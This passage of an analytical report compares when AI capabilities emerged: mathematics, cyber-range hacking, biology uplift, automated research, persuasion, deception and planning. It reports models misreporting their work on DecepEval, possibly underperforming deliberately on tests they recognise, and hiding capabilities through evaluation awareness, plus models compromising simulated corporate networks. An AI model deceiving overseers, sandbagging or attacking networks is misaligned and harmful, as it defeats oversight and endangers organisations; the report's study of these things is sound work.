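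The final jump looks larger than it was. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 original Tier 4 problems and removed 7, according to the changelog of *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). If all 19 faults had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, a flawless model could have scored only 62 per cent on the original set. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38 per cent may therefore have been much closer to the highest possible score than it seemed.

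The early Tier 4 scores on FrontierMath don't suggest that OpenAI's models trained on the answers, even though OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to many of the problems. Epoch AI withheld 20 of the 48 problems it used for testing, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55 per cent of those, compared with 25 per cent of the problems OpenAI could see. The difference was not statistically significant, but training on the answers would be expected to raise scores on the problems OpenAI could see.

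Models still fail to solve most open problems in mathematics. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tests them on 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3 per cent, or about two problems.

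People working with models have gone further. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, 17 million lines long in Lean, that he had found with Claude. A day later two organisations that maintain Lean and its main library certified the statement and proof as correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. But International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that he had steered the research towards a promising approach, so the proof doesn't show that Claude could have done it alone.

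Yudkowsky had accepted that an AI might solve this problem before any catastrophe, and Ngo had doubted that solving it would require a dangerous system. The proof is consistent with both views. It is less useful for predicting what comes after mathematics, because a Lean proof can be correct even if no one can explain it.

In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors. Even for a proof in Lean, a mathematician has to confirm that the code states the intended theorem. Until people have done these checks, counting all 722 as discoveries would be premature.

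### Hacking

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures models' time horizons on hacking tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it estimated that the 80 per cent horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* A horizon grows to almost three times its length in a year at the first rate, and almost six times at the second.

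Two models then beat both trends. AISI put the 80 per cent horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes about five doublings, or nearly two years at the faster rate. By spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was solving all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Six tasks are too few for a precise trend, and AISI timed people on only a few of them. But it also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which makes the models look weaker than they are.

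AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to break into. In one of them, The Last Ones, the model must carry out a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to gentic.news, and a later version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10. A capability can therefore improve considerably between versions that share a name, which makes the improvement harder to date.

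A harder range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. Its three linked groups of machines serve a fictional company's offices, administrators and researchers, and the attacker must take control of the researchers' Windows systems. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. From that record, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate is probably above 78 per cent, which is close to dependable. The model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

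These conditions favoured the attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, that no defenders were watching the network, and that one important Windows protection was turned off. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned against concluding that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, but thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks without help.

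OpenAI's declarations show the same rise. In February 2026 it treated a model as High in hacking for the first time, as a precaution. A model is High if it can write working attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex intrusions. It is Critical if it can find and exploit such flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. In OpenAI's tests, Astra escaped a hardened browser's protections and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

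The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 63 per cent of easy challenges, 30 per cent of medium ones and 39 per cent of hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the highest class. Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so what people consider difficult may be a poor guide to what is difficult for a model.

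GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, didn't remove that limit. In OpenAI's test of recent browser flaws, it ran its own code on the target in 53.5 per cent of attempts, up from 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. But it solved none of the 15 hardest challenges in Irregular's evaluation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). A model can therefore be at the top level of OpenAI's framework and still have plenty of room to improve. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi suggests that OpenAI may need a higher level.

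### Biology

OpenAI's first High declaration, in July 2025, was for biology and chemistry. It covered ChatGPT agent, a version of the company's chatbot that could operate a computer. OpenAI defined the threshold as the ability to help a novice cause severe biological harm. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this and was acting as a precaution.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic material. Some could use language models, and the others could use only the internet. About 5 per cent of those with language models and 7 per cent of those without completed the whole workflow, a difference that was not statistically significant. The few earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work were very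 small, short or both.

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Suppose a workflow has five steps and a model raises the chance of success at each from 50 to 60 per cent. The share of people who finish all five then rises from 3 to 8 per cent. With about 76 people in each group, that means six successes instead of two, a difference that could be luck. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore rules out a tenfold benefit for novices using those models, but not a doubling.

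AISI used a different measure and got a more worrying result. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus with a model's help as with the internet alone. But a protocol is a set of written instructions, and someone can write good instructions without being able to keep cells alive or avoid contaminating a sample. The two results are compatible if models are better at supplying knowledge than at making up for a lack of lab practice.

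Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with known kinds of weapon and a higher one for help with novel weapons. In September 2026 the company found that its models had reached only the lower one. It had already said in June, in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. OpenAI had not declared any model Critical in biology by the end of November, though it was preparing four scenarios to analyse what would happen when a model did reach that level.

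Tests of GPT-6.2 Astra give conflicting results on whether AI capability in biology is still improving. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes and no distinct step up. OpenAI's own tests at the High level showed a slight decline, while another evaluator, Sequitur Research, reported large improvements. thezvi's best guess is that the model recognised some of the tests and deliberately underperformed, in which case the scores understate its capability. The decline may instead have an ordinary cause.

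### Automated AI research

Most measures of automated AI research come from the companies that sell the models. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's software in May. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, because someone still has to decide what the code is for. In September Anthropic published a measure that better reflects such decisions, the share of AI research work that Claude "leads" under human supervision. That share rose from below 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, according to ratings made by Anthropic's own models.

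OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and someone had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. On 17 November, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which declared GPT-6.2 Astra the company's first publicly released model to reach High in self-improvement, the framework's category for automated AI research.

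thezvi lists the five tests behind this declaration. The model had to find out why past experiments at OpenAI had failed, make a calculation run faster on an OpenAI chip, and reduce the time needed to train a small language model. It also had to improve a model that someone else had trained, and compete at making predictions from data. All of these are part of AI research. None requires a model to choose a question that turns out to be worth a year's work.

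Kirgis and colleagues examined the harder part in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had written the papers judged the agents' results and rejected both. GPT-5.6 Sol did much the same on one of the papers. Two cases can't establish a success rate, and newer models may do better, but they illustrate that a system can run an experiment well and still produce poor research.

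If AI were already doing much of the research, we might expect AI progress to have sped up. The best evidence that it has is METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had become 1.9 times as fast, but the evidence from public models doesn't establish a sustained doubling. thezvi gives another possible explanation. Anthropic had been behind OpenAI on the ECI, and by November the two companies' best models were about level. A company catching up will advance faster than the leading edge even if AI contributes nothing to its research.

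### The dates together

The table separates measurements from developers' declarations. "Precaution" means that the developer applied a level's safeguards, or prepared to, without claiming that the model had reached that level.

| Date | Capability | Event | Kind of evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Mathematics | Best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 is about 5% | Measured | QbitAI |
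| July 2025 | Biology | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High | Precaution | OpenAI |
| November 2025 | Hacking | Length of task doubles every 8 months | Measured | AISI |
| February 2026 | Hacking | Estimated doubling time falls to 4.7 months | Measured | AISI |
| February 2026 | Hacking | OpenAI treats a model as High | Precaution | OpenAI |
| February 2026 | Biology | Trial of mid-2025 models finds no significant benefit to novices on its main outcome | Measured | *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* |
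| April 2026 | Hacking | Mythos Preview completes the 32-step range | Measured | AISI |
| July 2026 | AI research | Agents do the engineering, but experts reject both results | Measured | Kirgis and colleagues |
| August 2026 | AI research | Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research work | Self-reported | Anthropic |
| August 2026 | Hacking | OpenAI cannot rule out Critical for Astra | Precaution | OpenAI |
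| September 2026 | Hacking | OpenAI designates Astra Critical | Declared as reached | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | Mathematics | Astra scores 97.6% on a corrected Tier 4 | Measured | QbitAI |
| September 2026 | Biology | Lower threshold reached, higher one not | Declared | Anthropic |
| November 2026 | AI research | GPT-6.2 Astra is High in self-improvement | Declared as reached | thezvi |
| November 2026 | Mathematics | Lean groups verify a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by a mathematician and Claude | Measured | Mint |
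| December 2026 | Hacking | AISI reports that two Astra models solved Zero Energy | Measured | AISI |

### Mathematics and hacking in the same month

GPT-6 Astra reached Critical in hacking and saturated FrontierMath's hardest tier within the same month, which favours the shared-ability view. When OpenAI first tested the model, it also noticed significant advances in both coding and hacking.

Some of this coincidence is due to the way companies release models. Outsiders see a new model only every few months, so two capabilities that emerged weeks apart in training can appear on the same day. Suppose releases come every *R* months and two capabilities cross their thresholds *g* months apart, where *g* is less than *R*. If the first crossing is equally likely to fall at any point between releases, the chance that both appear in the same release is

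*P* = 1 − *g*/*R*

With a release every three months, two capabilities that cross their thresholds one month apart will appear in the same release two times out of three, and two that cross two months apart will do so one time in three. Astra's results therefore don't show whether advanced mathematics or hacking came first, but they are evidence against a gap of years between them.

Carlsmith counted hacking among the abilities that confer power, so its timing matters for the science-first history. It arrived alongside superhuman performance on hard mathematics problems, and before Anthropic or OpenAI had declared the highest level in biology. Ngo expected theorem-proving and programming to come early, and that has held up well. But programming is also most of what a hacker needs, so this science-like skill brought hacking with it.

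The way the models solved Zero Energy is better evidence of a shared ability than the dates are. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built tools when the existing ones failed. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI wrote in a blog post that the models may have greater autonomous problem-solving ability than their predecessors. Barnett and Gillen argued that a system able to overcome many new obstacles would have general methods of this kind. But the models may have learned to experiment only on computers, where every attempt produces a result within seconds.

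Specialised training still makes a difference. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's model for security work, found 40.3 per cent of the flaws in a test without access to the programs' source code, and did better than the general GPT-6 Astra. In the threshold model, this advantage is a specific part added to general ability. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of extra training from that of looser restrictions.

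GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper model that OpenAI released with GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 50.5 per cent on browser flaws, nearly as well as Astra. OpenAI designated both models Critical, the top level, in hacking. Only Astra reached High in self-improvement, even though the two were very close on OpenAI's version of the ECI. Sol's results may mean that hacking is easier than AI research, or only that OpenAI set the levels differently.

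### Why biology was flagged first

Biology reached High seven months before hacking, but hacking reached Critical first. This change in order is not strong evidence that the skills are separable, because the levels are defined differently in each field and nobody has shown that the two versions of High are equally hard. High in biology concerned help for a novice with a known threat, while High in hacking required either working attacks on well-defended systems or real help with a complex intrusion.

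A single shared ability could produce the same order. Suppose the thresholds for High and Critical were 150 and 185 in biology, and 159 and 168 in hacking. If general ability stood at 150 in July 2025 and rose by 15 points a year, it would reach High in hacking in February 2026 and Critical in September 2026, matching the actual dates. It would not reach Critical in biology until November 2027. These numbers are invented to fit, and because each label's threshold can be set freely, other numbers could fit any other order. The sequence of declarations therefore can't distinguish between the two views.

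Comparing successive models on the same tests is more informative, because the result doesn't depend on where anyone set a threshold. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the success rate on browser flaws rose by 22 points, and thezvi describes a huge jump in the test of training speed. SecureBio's biology results rose on some tests and fell on others, and Irregular's hacking results didn't improve. If exploiting browser flaws, speeding up training and biology all depended mostly on one general ability, the biology results should have risen as well. This is modest evidence for separate skills, weakened by Sequitur's contrary finding and by the possibility that the model held back.

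The need for physical skill is the most plausible reason for a lasting delay in biology. A model can recover a password by itself, but it needs a person to do the lab work of growing a virus. The model's reasoning may improve every few months while that person's lab skills stay the same. Better instructions can make up for some of the missing skill, and laboratory robots might eventually make up for more.

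Some of the delay may also come from slower measurement. AISI can rerun a cyber range as soon as a new model arrives, for a few hundred dollars a run. A trial with 153 people takes months, and the models in that trial were already out of date when researchers published it in February 2026. No comparable trial has tested the models of late 2026, so those models could help novices much more than the evidence shows.

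### The rival explanation: what a computer can check

Developers may have trained models hardest on mathematics and code because a computer can check the answers. Lean can verify a proof, and a program can test whether an attack recovered the password. Developers can then reward millions of attempts without paying anyone to read them. A cell culture takes days, and it can take years to find out whether a research idea is good. On this explanation, mathematics and hacking arrived together because both were easy to reward, even if the skills have little in common.

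This fits the overall order well, but so does the shared-ability view with suitable thresholds. Comparisons within one field are a better test because the subject stays the same and only the ease of checking changes. In AI research, models now do well at speeding up a calculation or a training run, where success can be measured by time. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested managed the engineering but failed when experts judged their findings. The agents could use the same knowledge of machine learning for both parts, so a lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain the difference.

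However, judging what is worth finding may be harder than engineering, in which case a single general ability would produce the same gap. The record doesn't clearly separate the effect of difficulty from that of ease of checking, because companies don't publish how much training they give each kind of task.

Ease of checking isn't enough by itself, as the Erdős problems demonstrate. Lean can verify any solution to them, yet Astra solved hardly any. Automatic rewards help only when a model sometimes succeeds. If it succeeds at a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that *n* independent attempts produce at least one reward is

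1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 64 attempts at a problem, a model that succeeds 10 per cent of the time is almost certain to earn a reward. One that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has only a 6 per cent chance, and will usually learn nothing from the problem. A developer can start with easier problems and work up, but the model must already be able to solve some of the problems at each new level. General ability can therefore determine which checkable skills are ready for training, and training then affects which of those improve fastest.

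The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If ease of checking is the main cause, biology and research judgement will lag until someone finds an easy way to score them, and could then advance as abruptly as mathematics did. A company that connected its models to an automated laboratory would have such a way to score biology. If general ability is the main cause, both should keep improving even without easy scoring, though perhaps more slowly, and a developer that left them out of its training would delay them only a little.

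## Persuasion, deception and strategic planning

The science-first history requires persuasion, deception and planning against opponents to arrive late. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted the opposite for persuasion, writing on 25 October 2023 that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" (quoted in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*). His forecast assumes that AI can gain skills separately, but he expected a dangerous one to arrive early.

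Part of the forecast is true almost by definition. A system with superhuman general intelligence would be better than people at everything, including persuasion, so superhuman persuasion can't arrive later. The forecast could be wrong only in saying that persuasion will arrive "well before" general intelligence. Comparing persuasion with a single other ability, such as original research, is more informative.

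### Bigger models or better training?

The largest experiments on AI persuasion had 76,977 participants, all adults in the UK. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had them talk by text with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared these participants' final ratings with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

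The models differed more than ten-thousandfold in the computing power, *C*, that developers had used to train them. The best-fitting line was

persuasive effect = constant + 1.59 × log₁₀ *C*

so ten times as much computing power added 1.59 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.07 to 2.13. The gain was 1.83 points among open models that the researchers had given identical conversational training. Among models that companies had finished in their own ways, it was only 0.32 points, and the interval ran from −1.18 to 1.85. Grok-3, for example, used an estimated twelve times as much computing power as GPT-4o, but it moved opinions by 9.1 points and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved them by 11.8.

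The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower than the March version in a direct comparison, although the two were probably the same size. On the fitted line, a developer would need about 160 times as much computing power (10^(3.5/1.59)) to get the same gain from scale alone. Scale matters more across the whole range of models, where a ten-thousandfold increase in computing power adds 6.4 points. General progress can therefore explain most of the difference between a very weak model and a very strong one, while the later stages of training determine which of two leading models is more persuasive.

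Some of the 3.5-point gain may come from general ability rather than training in persuasion, because OpenAI may have made GPT-4o better at many things between the two versions. Computing power is a poor measure of general ability when companies train their models differently. A better test would compare persuasion with a broad benchmark score such as the ECI.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. Having models imitate about 9,000 of the most successful conversations made no significant difference. They got better results by training another model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, then using it to choose among at least twelve candidate replies. This added 2.3 points to the open models and raised the smallest, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o, a far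 larger model. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average.

This method only chooses among replies that a model can already write, so it is closer to elicitation than to teaching a new skill. The small Llama model could be more persuasive than it was in its ordinary replies. A developer who tested only those replies would conclude that persuasion arrived later than it did.

Simple instructions also helped. Models told to rely on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told just to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values worked less well than the instruction just to be persuasive, and giving the model personal information about the listener added less than half a point. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.3-point shift in opinion.

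In these conversations, persuasion depended mainly on recalling relevant facts and arranging them into an argument. A scientist needs the same abilities, which makes it harder to build an AI scientist that can't persuade. Filtering sales manuals out of the training data wouldn't remove those abilities. The claims also didn't have to be true. When the March version of GPT-4o followed the instruction to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent, but it still became more persuasive.

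### Champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that first appeared in June, directly tested whether AI was more persuasive than skilled people, which the experiments above hadn't established. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 people. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, and the best persuader in each expert group won £1,000. The AI persuaders included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini.

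| Human persuaders | Number | Average change in opinion they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours studying how the AI would have handled their own conversations, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points. The AI normally sent 294-word messages almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (95 per cent interval from −1.7 to 1.6 points).

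So the AI argued about as well as a champion debater and wrote much faster. That speed could help any campaign that works through text messages, but it would help less in a spoken negotiation, where nobody could take in 294 words at once.

Claude Opus 4.6 also outperformed professional canvassers at raising money. In another experiment, participants who had earned a £1 bonus could give any part of it to Save the Children. Some first talked with Claude, and others with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, talking with a canvasser increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking with Claude increased it by 21 pence.

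The last of these conversations took place in May 2026. In July, Kirgis and colleagues reported that experts had rejected both results that AI agents produced from open research questions. On these tests, persuasion came before original research, which is the order Altman's forecast suggests and the reverse of the science-first history. But a conversation of about ten minutes is a much smaller task than a research project. Influencing someone over months would be a fairer comparison.

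### Changing a mind and managing a person

Someone who manipulates a colleague for six months has to win trust, remember every lie, notice suspicion and change plans when the colleague talks to a friend. By contrast, the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study were paid volunteers who talked to strangers about public policy for a median of 14 minutes and had no particular reason to resist persuasion.

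The effects also faded. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, five to ten months after the political conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so a single conversation with an AI still had a small effect months later. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero.

A system that talks to the same person every week might have a much larger effect. If each conversation had a lasting effect of 1.9 points and these effects added up, seven conversations would produce a lasting change as large as the immediate effect of one. But the later conversations might add almost nothing if they mostly repeated arguments the person had already heard. Hackenburg and colleagues recommend testing repeated conversations because they can't tell from their own experiments which possibility is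 closer to the truth.

People also form longer relationships with chatbots outside experiments. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025) argues that 2025 proved Altman right, and cites lawsuits and medical reports about people who became dependent on chatbots or developed delusions. In one case, a cognitively impaired 76-year-old man left home to meet a chatbot persona that had given him a made-up address. He fell on the way and later died.

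These serious cases don't establish superhuman skill at persuasion. Nobody compared the chatbots with human companions, and the reports concern a few terrible outcomes among a very large number of users. The Decoder attributes the influence to constant availability and constant agreement, neither of which requires a plan. A chatbot can do great harm by agreeing with a vulnerable person and still be unable to steer a wary one towards a chosen end. Altman seems to have had a similar concern by October 2025. According to the summary of his interview in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), accidental persuasion worried him more than intentional takeover.

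### The ability to deceive and the habit of deceiving

Deception requires more than persuasion does, because the deceiver has to keep track of both what is true and what the other person believes. Early results suggest that the ability to deceive grew along with general ability. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments by Hagendorff in which GPT-4 could carry out deceptive strategies, while a version of GPT-3 failed even in simple situations. In Hoodwinked, a game with a hidden killer, GPT-4 escaped detection as the killer more often than smaller models did. But GPT-4 was larger than its predecessors, learned from more data and had different later training, and it is unclear which of these differences mattered.

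*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) objects that Hagendorff's tests gave the model a goal it could achieve only by deception, so they don't show that a model would form such a goal by itself. This doesn't weaken the tests as evidence about the order of arrival, which concerns only ability. The paper also expects the ability to deceive to grow as larger models train on more examples of people deceiving one another. If that is the cause, the growth depends on particular data and is weaker evidence for a shared ability than it first appears.

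*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites earlier studies finding that models that reason at length tend to be better at producing deception than at detecting it. Both tasks involve understanding what someone else believes, but detection may need more of that ability because the detector has to infer the truth, which the liar already knows. The gap is therefore only weak evidence that the two skills are separable.

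Most recent tests measure models' tendency to deceive, and the results are mixed. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) pressured 27 models to contradict what they themselves said was true. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but less honest, with a rank correlation of about −0.6 between computing power and honesty. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) tested ordinary requests and found that deception tended to decrease in larger and newer models, with exceptions such as the step from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1.

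*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on 1,532 tasks in two versions, one routine and one in which the model had some reason to misreport its work. In all three kinds of task, every model deceived more often on average when it had such a reason. The table gives the rates for three Claude models in that second version.

| Kind of task | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 5 |
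|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting what a software tool did | 67% | 36% | 36% |
| Programming | 28% | 68% | 64% |
| Long tasks with changing facts | 97% | 79% | 83% |

Opus 5 is much more capable than Haiku 4.5, and it deceived about half as often when reporting on tools but more than twice as often when programming, so greater general ability doesn't consistently raise or lower the rate. Grok 4.5 had one of the lowest deception rates on routine long tasks (3 per cent) but the highest when it had a reason to misreport (99.6 per cent). These rates also don't measure skill at deception, because the test counts a false report as deception even if any careful supervisor would have seen through it.

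### Knowing when it is a test

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use could hide its capabilities. This would distort the whole record of when capabilities arrived, most of all for the ones that testers look for most carefully.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that evaluation awareness grows steadily with model size. It examined the internal activity of 15 open models with up to 70 billion parameters and found that larger models separated test prompts from ordinary ones more clearly. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 11 open models, including six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and found no such pattern. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemma 2 models fell from 0.76 at 2 billion parameters to 0.59 at 27 billion,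 while the Qwen models showed no steady trend in either direction. The 2025 study had excluded the Qwen models because their results looked anomalous and other researchers suspected that the models had seen test material in training.

Test awareness fell as models in one family grew, which suggests that it isn't simply a product of general ability. How a family was trained seems to matter at least as much as size. But both studies used models far weaker than today's best, and both measured whether the distinction was present inside the model, not whether the model acted on it.

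Models' awareness that they may be being tested is already a practical problem in evaluating frontier models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test. That assessment concerned the model's tendencies, but a low score for manipulation ability would also be hard to interpret, because such a model might either lack the ability or be hiding it.

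### Plans that meet resistance

An AI system could already negotiate and plan against people in 2022, when Meta's Cicero reached human-level performance at Diplomacy, according to *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026). In this board game, seven players bargain in private and then move their armies at the same time, so each has to win allies and guess who will betray them. Cicero was a specialised system and, like Stockfish, is evidence that one skill can arrive without the rest. But the science-first history depends on this particular skill arriving late. If abilities are separable, a developer with a reason to train for negotiation can develop it early as easily as another can delay it.

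General language models have a more uneven record. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had leading models from early 2026 play each other at chess, with 40 games per pair, and rated them on an Elo scale that sets the weakest model at zero. These ratings compare the models only with each other.

| Model | Rating |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 |
| o3 | 1009 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 |
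| Grok 4 | 773 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 |

The gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 corresponds to odds of more than 500 to 1. Yet Opus 4.5 was one of the best models of its time at long programming tasks, with a time horizon of nearly five hours. GPT-5.2 also did slightly worse than o3, an older OpenAI model. But within the Claude and Gemini families, the stronger model always did better. Similarly, scale predicted success at persuasion among models with the same later training, but not when different companies had done that training.

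The models received the current position and a full list of past moves at every turn, so poor memory can't explain the weak results. Some of the weakness may come from misreading the board, since a model lost the game if it failed four times to name a legal move. The models played about equally well in the opening, but their level of play differed more in the middle game, where memorised openings run out. The large gap between companies most likely comes from differences in training, though the companies don't publish how much chess they train their models on.

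Simulated businesses test planning over longer periods. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), a model runs a vending machine. Each task, such as ordering stock, is easy on its own, but performance often deteriorated as the simulation went on. *YC-Bench* (2026) describes the models in *Vending-Bench* as falling into loops of failure and rarely recovering.

A harder version, *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, October 2026), put each of five AI agents in charge of 20 machines for 180 simulated days. Four of the five did worse than a program that managed the stock by fixed rules. That program has no strategic insight, so those four agents were failing at something more basic than outwitting a competitor.

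Small errors may accumulate over the 180 days, as they do in any long chain of steps, without the agent noticing them in time to recover. The agent may instead have weak judgement and, for example, change a stocking plan that was working. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving an agent the fixed rules and a complete record of its past decisions. If it then matched the program, the trouble was probably memory, but if it kept departing from the rules and losing money, the trouble was judgement.

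Forecasting tests judgement separately from action. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a specialised system whose accuracy on ForecastBench, a test of questions about future events, was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. The best earlier language-model entries had errors of 0.107 to 0.145 on three sets of questions, compared with 0.074 to 0.115 for the superforecasters. The paper calls the search for relevant information arguably the most important part of such a system, so the earlier entries may have done worse partly because they lacked information, not judgement. It also calls ForecastBench relatively easy.

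In *WorldCup Arena* (2026), six models predicted the 2026 football World Cup while it was under way. They did 20 to 44 points better on questions about the whole tournament than on single matches. Luck decides many football matches, so even a perfect forecaster would find them harder to call, and the gap doesn't show that the models are weak at judging details. Forecasting also differs from strategic planning because nobody resists a forecast, while a strategist has to predict what opponents will do once they notice the plan.

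### Which of the three follows general ability

Of the three abilities, persuasion in short conversations has the strongest evidence of following general ability. It is the only one for which researchers varied the scale of many models while keeping the later training the same, and persuasiveness rose steadily with scale. The ability to deceive clearly improved between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but a difference between two generations doesn't establish a rate. Strategic planning follows general ability least closely, at least in chess, where one of the best programming models ranked near the bottom.

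Even the evidence on persuasion is weak. The research covered only models available by May 2025, found no clear effect of scale among commercial models, and used computing power as a proxy for general ability. For deception and planning, researchers would need to test a dozen or more models from several companies, with the same tools and enough elicitation effort, and compare the results with a score for general ability.

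Ngo's argument from evolution concerned competition, where each side gains by winning. The volunteers who talked politics with an AI had nothing to lose by changing their minds. AI has surpassed the experts at persuading willing listeners, but its skill against people with a reason to resist is still largely unmeasured.

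## Whether AI can help with safety before it can take over

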